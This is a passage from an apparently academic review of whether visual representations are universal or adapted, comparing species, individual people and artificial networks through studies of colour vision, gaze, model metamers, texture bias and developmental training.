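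Both steps of this inference are doubtful. Functional connectivity describes which regions are active together, not how a region arranges stimuli. Two animals could have the same pattern of connectivity and still differ in which stimuli they represent as similar. Researchers would have to measure representations in the same species to find out whether they follow the same pattern.

The step from evolutionary distance to adaptation is a larger problem, and a simple model shows why inheritance alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose that some feature of connectivity, $x$, changes by small random amounts in each generation. Two species start with the same value when they split, and each then drifts independently. After $t$ years, the expected squared difference between them is

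$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_A - x_B)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2 t$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random change per year. The difference grows with the time since the split, so close relatives resemble each other and distant ones do not. Adaptation often gives the same result, because close relatives also tend to live in similar ways.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare close relatives that live differently and distant relatives that live alike. In a hypothetical example, two groups of mammals split 80 million years ago, and within each group a day-active species and a night-active species split 20 million years ago. The table gives the expected squared differences between species, in arbitrary units, if the brain were affected only by drift or only by adaptation to the species' activity pattern.

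| Pair of species | Time since split (million years) | Drift only | Adaptation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group, different habits | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Different groups, same habits | 80 | 4 | 1 |
| Different groups, different habits | 80 | 4 | 4 |

The first two rows would decide between the explanations, which predict opposite orders for them. Real brains would probably show a mixture, and researchers could estimate how much a shared way of life adds after accounting for ancestry. They would need many independent pairs and would have to allow for brain size, which differs greatly between mammals and could affect connectivity regardless of the animal's habits.

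Anaesthesia during scanning could create a misleading pattern. Phillips and colleagues note that dogs may be the only animals that people can train to be scanned without sedation or restraint. Anaesthetics change how activity in different brain regions fluctuates together, which is what functional connectivity measures. If researchers scanned people awake and other species under anaesthetic, the drug could make people look more unusual than they are. This effect would be harder to spot if the drug or dose also varied with the kind of animal.

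Face regions would be a useful trait to compare. According to Bunford and colleagues, brain activity sensitive to faces has been found in sheep as well as in primates. Dogs are more closely related to sheep than to people, so if sheep brains responded more to faces than to backs of heads and dog brains still did not, evolutionary distance alone could not explain the pattern. Dogs might still have lost a face region by chance. The case for adaptation would become strong if many separate groups of mammals that recognise one another by face had face regions, and their close relatives that rely on smell did not.

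## Differences between individuals of one species

Comparisons between species are hard to interpret because species differ in ancestry, body, brain and senses all at once. Two people share nearly all of these, so a difference in how they represent the same thing has fewer possible causes. They may have inherited different receptors, learned from different experiences or made different assumptions about an ambiguous scene. Bosch and colleagues cite all three as evidence against universality. Many of the differences are systematic, but the evidence that they are adaptive is much more mixed.

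### Inherited colour vision

Humans usually have three types of colour receptor, which are most sensitive to short, middle and long wavelengths. In about 6 per cent of men, a gene variant moves the middle receptor's peak sensitivity closer to the long one's, or the long one's peak closer to the middle one's. This condition, anomalous trichromacy, is milder than lacking a receptor type. According to *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies*, the two peaks are normally about 25 nanometres apart, but only 1 to 12 in anomalous trichromats.

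The earlier formula for two bell-shaped receptors gives a rough estimate of how wavelength discrimination worsens as the peaks get closer together. With the same curve width and sensitivity to changes in the ratio as before, a person whose peaks are 25 nanometres apart can distinguish wavelengths that differ by about 3 nanometres. The wavelengths must differ by about 6.5 nanometres if the peaks are 12 nanometres apart, and by 78 if they are 1 nanometre apart. Yet anomalous trichromats often name colours and judge their similarity much as other people do, which suggests that the brain partly compensates for the weak signal.

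Colour-deficient people can also see differences that other people miss. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, studied deuteranomaly, the most common form of colour deficiency, in which the middle receptor's sensitivity is shifted towards the long one's. Two paints look identical to someone with normal colour vision if they produce the same responses in the short, middle and long receptors, say 0.5 in the middle and 0.6 in the long. But a shifted receptor might respond to them with 0.55 and 0.62. A man who has it in place of the middle one can tell the paints apart, because the ratios of its response to the long receptor's are 0.92 and 1.03. As with the person and the bee, neither person's colour vision is a coarser version of the other's.

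Colour deficiency may have other benefits. Widayati, Saito and colleagues (2019) note in *Color Perception in Protanomalous Female Macaca fascicularis* that animals with only two receptor types are better at spotting a textured target behind red-green camouflage, because the misleading colours do not distract them. Doron, Sterkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Spatial visual function in anomalous trichromats* that anomalous trichromats had sharper vision, better contrast sensitivity and better depth perception than people with normal colour vision. These advantages could have helped the variants persist, but the variants may also have persisted because they did little harm. Showing that the advantages mattered would require evidence that they led people with the variants to leave more offspring.

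### Women with four receptor types

The genes for the middle- and long-wavelength receptors are on the X chromosome. Women have two X chromosomes, and each receptor cell uses only one of them, more or less at random. About 12 per cent of women carry a gene for a receptor with shifted sensitivity on one X chromosome and the normal genes on the other. They therefore have four types of colour receptor and could in principle see an extra dimension of colour.

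Their brains would have to use the extra signal, but they may not need to have evolved specially to do so. In most monkey species of the Americas, males have two types of colour receptor, while about two thirds of females inherit a third and so see more colours. Some mice also learned to make new distinctions between colours after researchers gave them a human receptor gene.

Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, tested mothers of children with anomalous colour vision. In one test, each woman saw three lights in quick succession, two of them pure orange and one a mixture of red and green, and had to pick the odd one out. A person with three receptor types cannot tell some of these mixtures from the orange. Of the 18 carriers of deuteranomaly who took the test, 17 made errors in much the same range as other people.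 The other made no errors with any mixture and was just as accurate two months later.

In another test, participants rated how different 15 coloured discs looked from one another. The set included pairs that only someone with a shifted receptor should be able to distinguish. An extra dimension matching the shifted receptor's signal appeared in the ratings of four of the nine carriers tested, six of ten sons with deuteranomaly, and none of 16 people without the gene. Only the woman with the perfect score both showed the extra dimension and passed the test with lights.

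Jordan and colleagues report that one of 24 carriers of deuteranomaly behaved as a tetrachromat, a person with four-receptor colour vision, on all their tests. Not all 24 took every test, so this is not a precise estimate of how common such women are. Genetic analysis put the spectral gap between the woman's shifted and long receptors at 12 nanometres. Another carrier had a gap of 11 nanometres but showed no sign of the extra dimension of colour vision, so having four well-separated types of receptor is evidently not enough to produce it.

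Since so few carriers seem to benefit, Jordan and colleagues doubt that the variant persists because it improves women's colour vision. They suggest that any advantage may go to the carriers' sons instead.

### Brain regions for words and Pokémon

Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until recently, so nobody could have inherited a brain region that evolved for reading. Yet literate adults have an area on the left side of the visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults who had learned to read in childhood, later in life or not at all, and found that the area's response to words increased with reading skill. Damage to the area can leave people unable to read fluently even though they can still see and speak. The area therefore seems to develop through reading and to be important for it, which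 makes it a good example of an adaptive difference that comes from learning.

In 2019 Jesse Gomez and colleagues scanned 11 adults who had played Pokémon games intensively from an early age and 11 who had not. The players' brains responded more distinctly to Pokémon characters, and the responses were in a similar place across players. The researchers attributed this location to the small screens of handheld consoles, which children look at with the centre of their vision.

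Playing the game in childhood predicts the difference, but children who were drawn to the game might already have had unusual brains. Experiments on monkeys make learning a more likely explanation. *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain* (Kollenda, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) describes monkeys raised without seeing faces. These monkeys did not develop the usual face regions. They looked less at faces and more at hands, and the cortex where face regions normally develop responded more selectively to hands.

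### Where people look

People also choose much of their own visual input. Kollenda and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 102 people who looked at the same pictures. The person most inclined to look first at text did so 4.7 times as often as the person least inclined to. For faces, the ratio was about two. Each person's habits were very consistent from one half of the pictures to the other.

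In *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations*, Borovska and de Haas (2024) tested whether such habits make people's brain responses diverge. They scanned 19 people watching an animated *Shaun the Sheep* film, either looking around freely or keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. For every pair of viewers, they fitted a linear map from one person's brain activity to the other's, then used it on new parts of the film to identify which of several hundred snippets the second person was watching. The table gives the average success rate over the 171 pairs.

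| Brain area | Eyes on the centre | Looking freely | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 45% | 24% | 0.24% |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 28% | 24% | 0.24% |

Free viewing made the responses stronger, so the drop was not due to a weaker signal. Pairs of people who looked at places farther apart on the screen in a separate session had less similar responses in both areas. In inferior temporal cortex, responses also diverged more when one person looked at faces or text more than the other did.

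This does not show that the two people would represent the same input differently. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small parts of the visual field, so if one person looks at a sheep and the other at the farmer, corresponding cells in the two people receive different parts of the film. The same person's responses would also change if she moved her eyes differently on a second viewing.

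Kollenda and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning 61 people who kept their eyes on the centre while faces, invented words and other images appeared there. They measured how distinctly each person's brain represented a category $c$ out of six:

$$D_c = r_{c,c} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c' \neq c} r_{c,c'}$$

Here $r_{c,c}$ is the correlation between activity patterns for the same category in separate scans, and $r_{c,c'}$ is the correlation between patterns for different categories. People who tended to look first at faces had more distinct representations of faces (a correlation of 0.38), and those who looked first at text had more distinct representations of words (0.44). Gaze habits therefore correlate with differences in representation even when everyone receives the same input.

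It is less clear whether these differences are useful. Among 34 people, those with more distinct representations of faces tended to recognize faces better, and among 25 people, those with more distinct representations of words tended to read invented words faster. Both correlations were 0.44, but the link with reading real words was weak and not statistically significant. Kollenda and colleagues suspect that gaze and representation shape each other during childhood, but their data come only from adults and cannot test this. Genes also influence where people look, so experience may not be the only cause.

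### Objects from a person's own life

Individual differences are easy to miss when everyone views the same unfamiliar pictures. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, therefore also showed people pictures of objects that were personally meaningful to them. They scanned each person on two days and, as in RSA, made a table of the distances between that person's brain responses to the objects.

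To show that an arrangement is characteristic of one person, researchers need to find that it matches that person's arrangement on another day better than it matches anyone else's. One way to measure this is

$$U_i = \rho\big(d_i^{(1)}, d_i^{(2)}\big) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \rho\big(d_i^{(1)}, d_j^{(2)}\big)$$

where $d_i^{(1)}$ and $d_i^{(2)}$ are person $i$'s distances on the two days, and $m$ is the number of people. If people differed only through measurement noise, $U_i$ would be zero on average. Charest and colleagues found that the arrangements were stable across days and unique to each person, both in early visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex.

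Participants also judged how different the objects were. Distances in inferior temporal cortex generally predicted these judgements. When the objects were personally meaningful, the distances also predicted how each person's judgements differed from other people's. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports that, for objects of a single kind, activity in two areas further along the visual pathway matched each person's own ratings of how similar the objects looked.

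These personal differences recur and are related to what people report seeing, even though the usual noise ceiling treats them as noise. They probably come from each person's history with the objects. The study did not test whether the differences help people. They might help people recognise their own belongings, or they might just be a record of past encounters.

### The dress

In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw it as white and gold and others as blue and black. The actual dress was blue and black. People saw different colors even when they looked at the same screen, so the disagreement had to come from differences between the viewers.

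To see a surface's colour, the brain has to allow for the light falling on it, which the photograph of the dress leaves unclear. Suppose part of the dress sends 0.45 units of red light and 0.60 units of blue to the eye. If the light falling on it is bluish, with 0.60 units of red and 0.80 of blue, the surface must reflect three quarters of each, so it is a pale neutral colour. If the light is yellowish, with 0.90 units of red and 0.75 of blue, the surface must reflect half of the red and four fifths of the blue, so it is blue.

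One explanation is that people resolve the ambiguity with assumptions based on the light they have encountered before. In the language of probability,

$$P(\text{light} \mid \text{photo}) \propto P(\text{photo} \mid \text{light})\,P(\text{light})$$

If the photograph is about equally likely under either kind of light, the viewer's prior expectation, $P(\text{light})$, determines which light they infer. *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"* (Witzel, Racey and O'Regan, 2017) argues that such implicit assumptions fully account for the differences between viewers.

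*Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (Wallisch, 2017) surveyed 13,417 people online, in two rounds a year apart, about what they saw at first.

| Colours seen | 2015 (8,084 people) | 2016 (5,333 people) |
|---|---|---|
| White and gold | 59% | 56% |
| Blue and black | 27% | 31% |
| Blue and gold | 9% | 7% |
| Other or switching | 5% | 7% |

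People who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see white and gold. The explanation predicts this because shadows are bluish. The share who saw white and gold varied with this belief by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. However, people answered after seeing the dress, so some may have concluded that it was in shadow because they saw it as white.

Sleeping habits are less open to this objection, since seeing the dress as white does not change when a person gets up. Wallisch reasoned that early risers see more daylight and should assume bluish light, while people who stay up late see more yellowish artificial light. Early risers were indeed more likely to see white and gold, and late risers were more likely to think that the light was artificial. But Wallisch did not measure how much of each kind of light people had seen, and a twin study he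 cites attributes about a third of the variation to genes.

Laboratory studies give more direct evidence that assumptions about lighting matter. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, found that the two groups of viewers disagreed about the colour of the light in the foreground but not about its intensity or direction. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested 24 people from each group and found that the groups disagreed less when scrambling the picture removed some of the lighting information.

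Allowing for the colour of the light helps people recognise an object at both noon and dusk. If people's expectations come from the light they usually encounter, viewers who disagree about the dress may be applying this same rule with different past experience of light. Efficient coding similarly gives two flies in different habitats different codes. The disagreement about the dress need not benefit anyone, and the people who saw it as white and gold were wrong.

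### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Bosch and colleagues also argue that people from different cultures can be subject to different illusions. The classic example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins that spread outwards looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it. Researchers dispute the evidence that this illusion varies across cultures.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins folded inward looks shorter than an equally long line with fins spread outward. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested people in more than a dozen societies, most of them in Africa, and measured how much longer the line with folded fins had to be before the two looked equal. For Americans in Evanston, Illinois, it had to be about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari judged the lengths almost correctly.

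The researchers attributed this to the surroundings in which people grow up. In a world of rectangular buildings, outward fins often belong to the far corner of a room, and folded fins to the near corner of a building. If two edges cast equally long images on the eye, the farther one must be longer, so someone who has learned to read corners this way will usually judge lengths better. On this explanation, the illusion is a side effect of a skill that suits built surroundings, and the difference between cultures would be a good example of adaptation.

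Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this account in 2025. They pointed out that several other species, including fish and birds, are susceptible to the illusion. It works with curves in place of straight fins, and people can feel it by touch, even if they have been blind from birth. Children born blind experienced it soon after surgery gave them sight, before they could have spent years looking at corners. Amir and Firestone also argued that the cross-cultural findings are inconsistent.

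The results from touch and from the newly sighted children make it very unlikely that the illusion depends on growing up among buildings, even if the rectangular cages and tanks of laboratory animals could explain the animal results. The illusion may still be stronger in some societies than in others, because experience could strengthen or weaken an illusion that has another cause. Until researchers establish how much its strength varies between societies, the illusion is weak evidence for either side.

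### How closely two brains agree

People who emphasise individual differences may underestimate how much members of a species have in common. To measure what two brains share, researchers need to decide how flexible the map between them can be. Matching neurons one to one is too strict, because brains differ in their numbers of neurons, but an arbitrarily complicated map may make quite different areas look alike.

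Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose letting the animals settle the question. For a set of possible maps $F$, the average accuracy between animals can be written as

$$A(F) = \operatorname*{average}_{i \neq j}\; \max_{f \in F}\; \text{accuracy}\big(f(X_i),\, X_j\big)$$

where $X_i$ is animal $i$'s activity in some brain area, and accuracy refers to stimuli left out of the fitting. The inter-animal transform class is the smallest set $F$ that makes $A(F)$ as high as possible. One-to-one matching of neurons is a smaller set than all linear maps, which are in turn a smaller set than all the maps a deep network could learn. Even the best map may be imperfect, because one animal may distinguish stimuli that another confuses, as the men with a shifted receptor do.

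The researchers first examined artificial networks trained from different starting weights, where they could measure every unit. Linear maps predicted the units' summed inputs very well but their outputs only moderately well, because each unit passes its summed input through a nonlinear function to produce its output. In a hypothetical example, animal A has two neurons with inputs $a$ and $b$, animal B has one neuron with input $a+b$, and all three neurons turn an input $u$ into the output $\ln(1+e^u)$.

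| Inputs $a$, $b$ | Outputs of A's neurons | Output of B's neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, −1 | 1.31, 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3, −3 | 3.05, 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 2, 2 | 2.13, 2.13 | 4.02 |

No weighted sum of A's outputs, even with a constant added, gives all four of B's outputs. But B's outputs can be calculated exactly by working back from A's outputs to the inputs, adding those inputs and applying the curve again. A linear comparison would therefore suggest that the animals represent different things, when they differ only in how their neurons combine the same signals.

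Thobani and colleagues tried an approximate version of this method on recordings from 31 mice that had viewed 118 stimuli. It predicted one mouse's neurons from the others' better than linear maps did, and linear maps did much better than matching single neurons. It was also strict enough to keep different brain areas distinct. In scans of people, linear maps did about as well, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of the curve.

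Recordings from monkeys also show partial agreement. Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, showed 640 images to eight macaques. Some neurons had close counterparts in other animals, but many did not. Linear maps explained only about 60 per cent of the variance between individuals, even after the researchers accounted for recording only a sample of neurons. Kar and DiCarlo conclude that part of the relationship between individuals is nonlinear.

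Some of the remaining 40 per cent may come from the kind of curve in the example, which a better map could undo, so the figure does not measure how much the monkeys' information differs. The rest may reflect real differences between the animals, but nobody has shown what predicts them or whether they are useful. As with the comparison between mice, the result also sets a realistic target for artificial networks.

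### Adaptation, learning and unexplained variation

Reading provides the best evidence of adaptation among these cases. The word region develops in people who learn to read, and damage to it impairs reading. The Pokémon responses, the personal arrangements of familiar objects and probably much of the disagreement over the dress reflect learning from different input, but there is no clear evidence that the differences are useful. Gaze habits mostly belong in this group too, although genes contribute and the links with face recognition hint at a benefit. Inherited variants of colour vision are highly systematic and help with some tasks, but nobody has shown that they persist because they help. The unexplained variation among macaques has no known benefit.

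The capped version of universality already allows for most differences that come from learning from different input. With more shared experience, two people might come to represent each other's bicycles in the same way. Reading is harder to explain this way, because learning to represent one thing well may leave less cortex for another. In Kollenda and colleagues' study, people who tended to look first at text had less distinct representations of faces, with a correlation of −0.36. If this reflects competition for limited cortex, two people who have seen all the same things could still differ, depending on which things each person most needed to recognise.

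## Differences between artificial networks and people

An artificial network differs from a person in almost everything that could shape a representation, including its data, its tasks and its lack of a body. When the two represent something differently, the network may be an unfinished version of a better system, as a defender of strong universality would argue. It may have learned what suits its own data and objective, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. Or its training may not have determined some features, which then depended on chance.

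### Images that a network cannot tell apart

To recognise a cup from any angle, a visual system has to respond in much the same way to many different images. Researchers call this stability across inputs an invariance. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for invariances that networks have and people lack in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

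They gave a network a photograph, for example of a bear, and recorded the activity $A$ in one of its layers. They then gave it an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 small steps to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A'$ is the activity that the adjusted image produces in the same layer. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout. When the result is close to zero, the image is a model metamer, which the network treats as almost identical to the photograph from that layer onwards. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights that look the same despite containing different wavelengths.

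If a network had the same invariances as people, people should see the same object in its metamers as in the original photographs. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. In most networks, metamers from early layers were fully recognisable and looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing by the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This decline occurred in all ten standard object-recognition networks the researchers tested, in networks that had learned without labels, and in two speech networks whose metamers people had to match to one of 793 words.

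Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of standard networks when Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the rest. The metamers that were hard for other networks to recognise were also hard for people. The researchers conclude that each network has invariances of its own. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore does not reflect a general difference between the two.

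Suppose that in every training photograph, cats have pointed ears and striped fur, and dogs have neither. Either feature is enough to label every photograph correctly, so one network could learn to use only the ears and another only the fur. A cat metamer for the first network must have pointed ears, but its fur can look like anything, so the second network may call it a dog. A person who looks at both features would be unsure.

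This result is a problem for both sides. Many of the networks learned the same task, naming objects, from the same photographs, yet they acquired different invariances. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes a network's peculiar invariances to its training data and architecture, which Bosch and colleagues count as constraints. Even if that is right, nobody has shown that a network benefits from treating a bear and a patch of noise as the same.

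Adversarial training removes some of these invariances, which partly supports a possible universalist reply that better training would remove them. Researchers repeatedly make tiny changes to an image, designed to mislead the network, and train it to give the right answer anyway. The metamers of networks trained this way were more recognisable, both to people and to other networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not make them more recognisable. But late metamers remained harder to recognise than ordinary photographs in every network tested, and the networks that best resisted misleading changes did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

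People might also have invariances of their own. Researchers cannot make a metamer for a person, because that would require recording and controlling far more brain activity than anyone can. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, since changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks, but this does not show that people lack them.

Metamers are also very unlike the images a network is trained on, so they provide little evidence about how it arranges its representations of ordinary photographs. Across the 26 vision networks, how recognisable a network's metamers were had no statistically reliable relation to how well it predicted activity in the visual cortex. Two networks can therefore match the brain about equally well on natural images but differ greatly on other kinds of images.

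### Copies with different starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of chance by training ten copies of a nine-layer network on the same small pictures in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The copies sorted pictures into ten categories with similar accuracy, between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent.

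The researchers then gave each copy 1,000 new pictures and compared the copies layer by layer with RSA. They squared the correlations between the copies' distances to get the share of variation the copies had in common. It was high in the first layer but only 44 per cent in the last. In two other architectures, the lowest values were 71 and 62 per cent. For the nine-layer network, changing the starting weights had about as much effect as training on entirely different pictures of the same categories.

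The copies differed mostly in how they represented pictures within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category and compared only the distances between these averages, the copies shared 88 per cent of the variation. This is because the training task requires a network to separate frogs from ships, but does not reward it for placing one frog closer to a second frog than to a third.

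These differences fit idiosyncrasy much better than adaptation, because they came from random starts rather than ecological constraints, and no copy gained a clear advantage from its own arrangement. This is a problem for Bosch and colleagues' claim that the differences between networks are adaptive. They can still reply that the copies agreed on the positions of the categories, which their shared task constrained.

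Training moved the copies apart, although universalists might expect it to bring them together. Agreement was highest after the first pass through the pictures and fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. This does not refute the claim of Huh and colleagues, because small networks with one simple task are far from the conditions in which they expect convergence. Constraining the networks by randomly silencing 60 per cent of their units during training, a common way to stop a network from memorising its data, raised the shared variation in the last layer from 44 to about 65 per cent.

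Anyone who attributes a difference between two networks to their goals or architecture should therefore check that it is larger than the difference between copies of one network. Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) used a related baseline in *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*. They compared 19 networks from several families and altered the images slightly, in ways that barely affected the networks' accuracy. For most pairs of networks, the representations differed by more than the effect of these alterations, and by more than the effect of choosing other pictures from the same categories. Architecture accounted for 96.5 per cent of the variation in how much the alterations disturbed a representation, though some of this may be due to training data and objectives, which also differed between some of the networks.

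*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also supports a role for design, finding that networks from the same family were much more alike than networks from different families. Networks trained on the same dataset were not significantly more alike than two monkeys, although two animals are a rough standard for comparison.

### Which images divide networks

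A single similarity score cannot show whether two networks disagree a little about every image or a lot about a few. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, developed a score for individual images. They rotate each network's arrangement of a set of training images to match the average of all the networks as closely as possible, recalculate the average, and repeat until it settles. They then apply the same rotations to the networks' responses to new images. For a new image $j$, the agreement among $N$ networks is

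$$S_j = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{p \neq q} \cos(y_{pj},\, y_{qj})$$

where $y_{pj}$ is network $p$'s rotated response and the cosine is 1 when two responses point in the same direction. Hosseini and colleagues had also sorted stimuli by agreement, but in their method a sentence could count as agreed or disputed depending on the other sentences in the set. Here each new image has a score of its own.

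The rotations worked well for 21 networks trained with labels. The researchers took one network's response to an image and looked for the closest match among another network's responses to 5,000 new images. For every network, the closest match belonged to the same image more than 64 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance.

Networks agreed most about clear, typical examples of a category and least about cluttered, ambiguous or unusual ones. Their representations of an image were also more similar when more of them gave it the same label, whether or not the label was right. However, agreement between networks was not significantly related to how memorable, nameable or recognisable people found an image.

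Saha and colleagues found that trained networks disagreed about much the same images whether they were large or small, and whether or not they were trained with labels. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. The disagreement seems to reflect a shared difficulty with hard images more than distinct ways of representing the world in each kind of network. However, the networks may all share a human-centred bias, which this test could not reveal.

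### What became of texture bias

For several years, the best-known difference between networks and people was texture bias. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape bias is

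$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Adults score about 0.96, and standard networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4.

The gap between networks and people has since narrowed. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on much larger datasets relied more on shape and handled distorted images about as well as people, although they still made mistakes on different images. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters reached a shape bias of 0.87. These results support Huh and colleagues' expectation that differences will shrink with scale. But some differences remain even when networks rely more on shape. Feather and colleagues tested networks that had a stronger shape bias because they were trained on images with altered textures. Metamers generated from the late layers of these networks were as unrecognisable to people as those from standard networks.

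The original test may also have exaggerated the gap. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network identifying 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one identifying 80 and 20 per cent. They also asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures in the 2018 pictures. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not make out the texture.

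Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by removing one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture in some pictures. They cut others into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes if the pieces are small. A standard network of an older design kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shapes. Without local shapes, twenty people kept 76 per cent and the same network design trained with newer methods kept 62 per cent, so much of the difference came from training rather than architecture.

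Burgert and colleagues also compared networks trained on images from different fields. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis, because the information a network uses seems to depend on what its images contain. A forest in a satellite image has no outline like a cat's, so relying on shape might make the network perform worse.

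In a small test, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still mostly followed texture, while networks guided by language during training moved towards shape. The test used the same kind of conflicting pictures, so Kim and colleagues' objections may apply to it. Using a different method, Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on images and text together came closest to people.

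### A baby's visual diet

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference could explain why networks rely less on shape than people do. They combined decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 into a program that increases the sharpness, colour and contrast of a network's training images as training goes on.

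To imitate poor contrast vision, the program splits each image into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deletes those weaker than a threshold. At an age of $t$ months the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the image's strongest pattern and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale that reaches 1 in adulthood. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. An adult's threshold is zero, so nothing is deleted.

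On a dataset of 1.5 million images, a network with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34. One version of the visual diet raised this to 0.90, within the human range. The researchers then gave other networks only part of the diet.

| Aspects of vision that matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

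Contrast had a much larger effect than blur, which earlier studies had concentrated on. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall form, while weak ones carry texture. A network that received the same alterations in random order relied less on shape than one that received them in order of age.

To check that a high shape bias did not come only from weaknesses in the test, the researchers also used pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape. The ordinary network found the shape in 9 per cent of them and the network with the strongest diet in 36 per cent. GPT-4o found it in 15 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21 per cent, though both are now old models. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, which also has a high shape bias, found it in only 14 per cent.

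These experiments come closer to showing adaptation than comparisons of finished networks, because the researchers changed the training and then measured what the network gained. Networks trained on the diet were more robust to blur, noise, bad weather and misleading changes to the image. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports better robustness in networks trained without labels on videos whose colour, sharpness and continuity over time were modelled on infancy.

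Whether ordinary networks are imperfect or merely suited to sharp photographs depends on which version of the diet they are compared with. Lu and colleagues found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary photographs. One version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so a network that only had to name sharp photographs would do better without it. Another version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and raised accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent, so ordinary training had not produced the best network even for naming ordinary photographs, as a universalist might have suspected.

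### Better performance and the match to brains

For years, better networks also resembled brains more closely, as one would expect if the two were converging on the same representation. In 2025, Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued that this relation no longer held. On three benchmarks of how well networks match primate vision, they found that the match had stopped improving, and in some cases got worse, as networks approached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the best networks now succeed by using visual strategies that differ from those of primates.

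This is stronger evidence against universality than the failures of weak networks, because these networks are good at the task. It fits the finding in mice that networks better at naming objects did not predict neural responses better, and Mahner and colleagues' finding that accuracy did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions. A universalist could answer that naming objects in internet photographs is still a narrow task, and that a network could improve at it by exploiting details that would be useless elsewhere.

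Training networks on human judgements may bring them closer to people where improving their performance does not. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues further trained networks to match human judgements of which objects are alike. The networks then agreed more with people on new judgements and improved on several standard tests. Earlier work by Muttenthaler's group, cited by Burgert and colleagues, found that agreement with human concepts depends more on the training signal than on the size of the network.

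Such training might also make networks more like one another, since Mahner and colleagues found that networks with more universal dimensions predict human judgements better. But the networks would be converging on how people arrange objects, because people supplied the target. The Umwelt hypothesis also predicts convergence when systems gain a shared constraint. The improvement on standard tests is more interesting for a universalist because it suggests that the human arrangement is useful beyond imitating people, although people designed those tests too.

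### One pathway out of three

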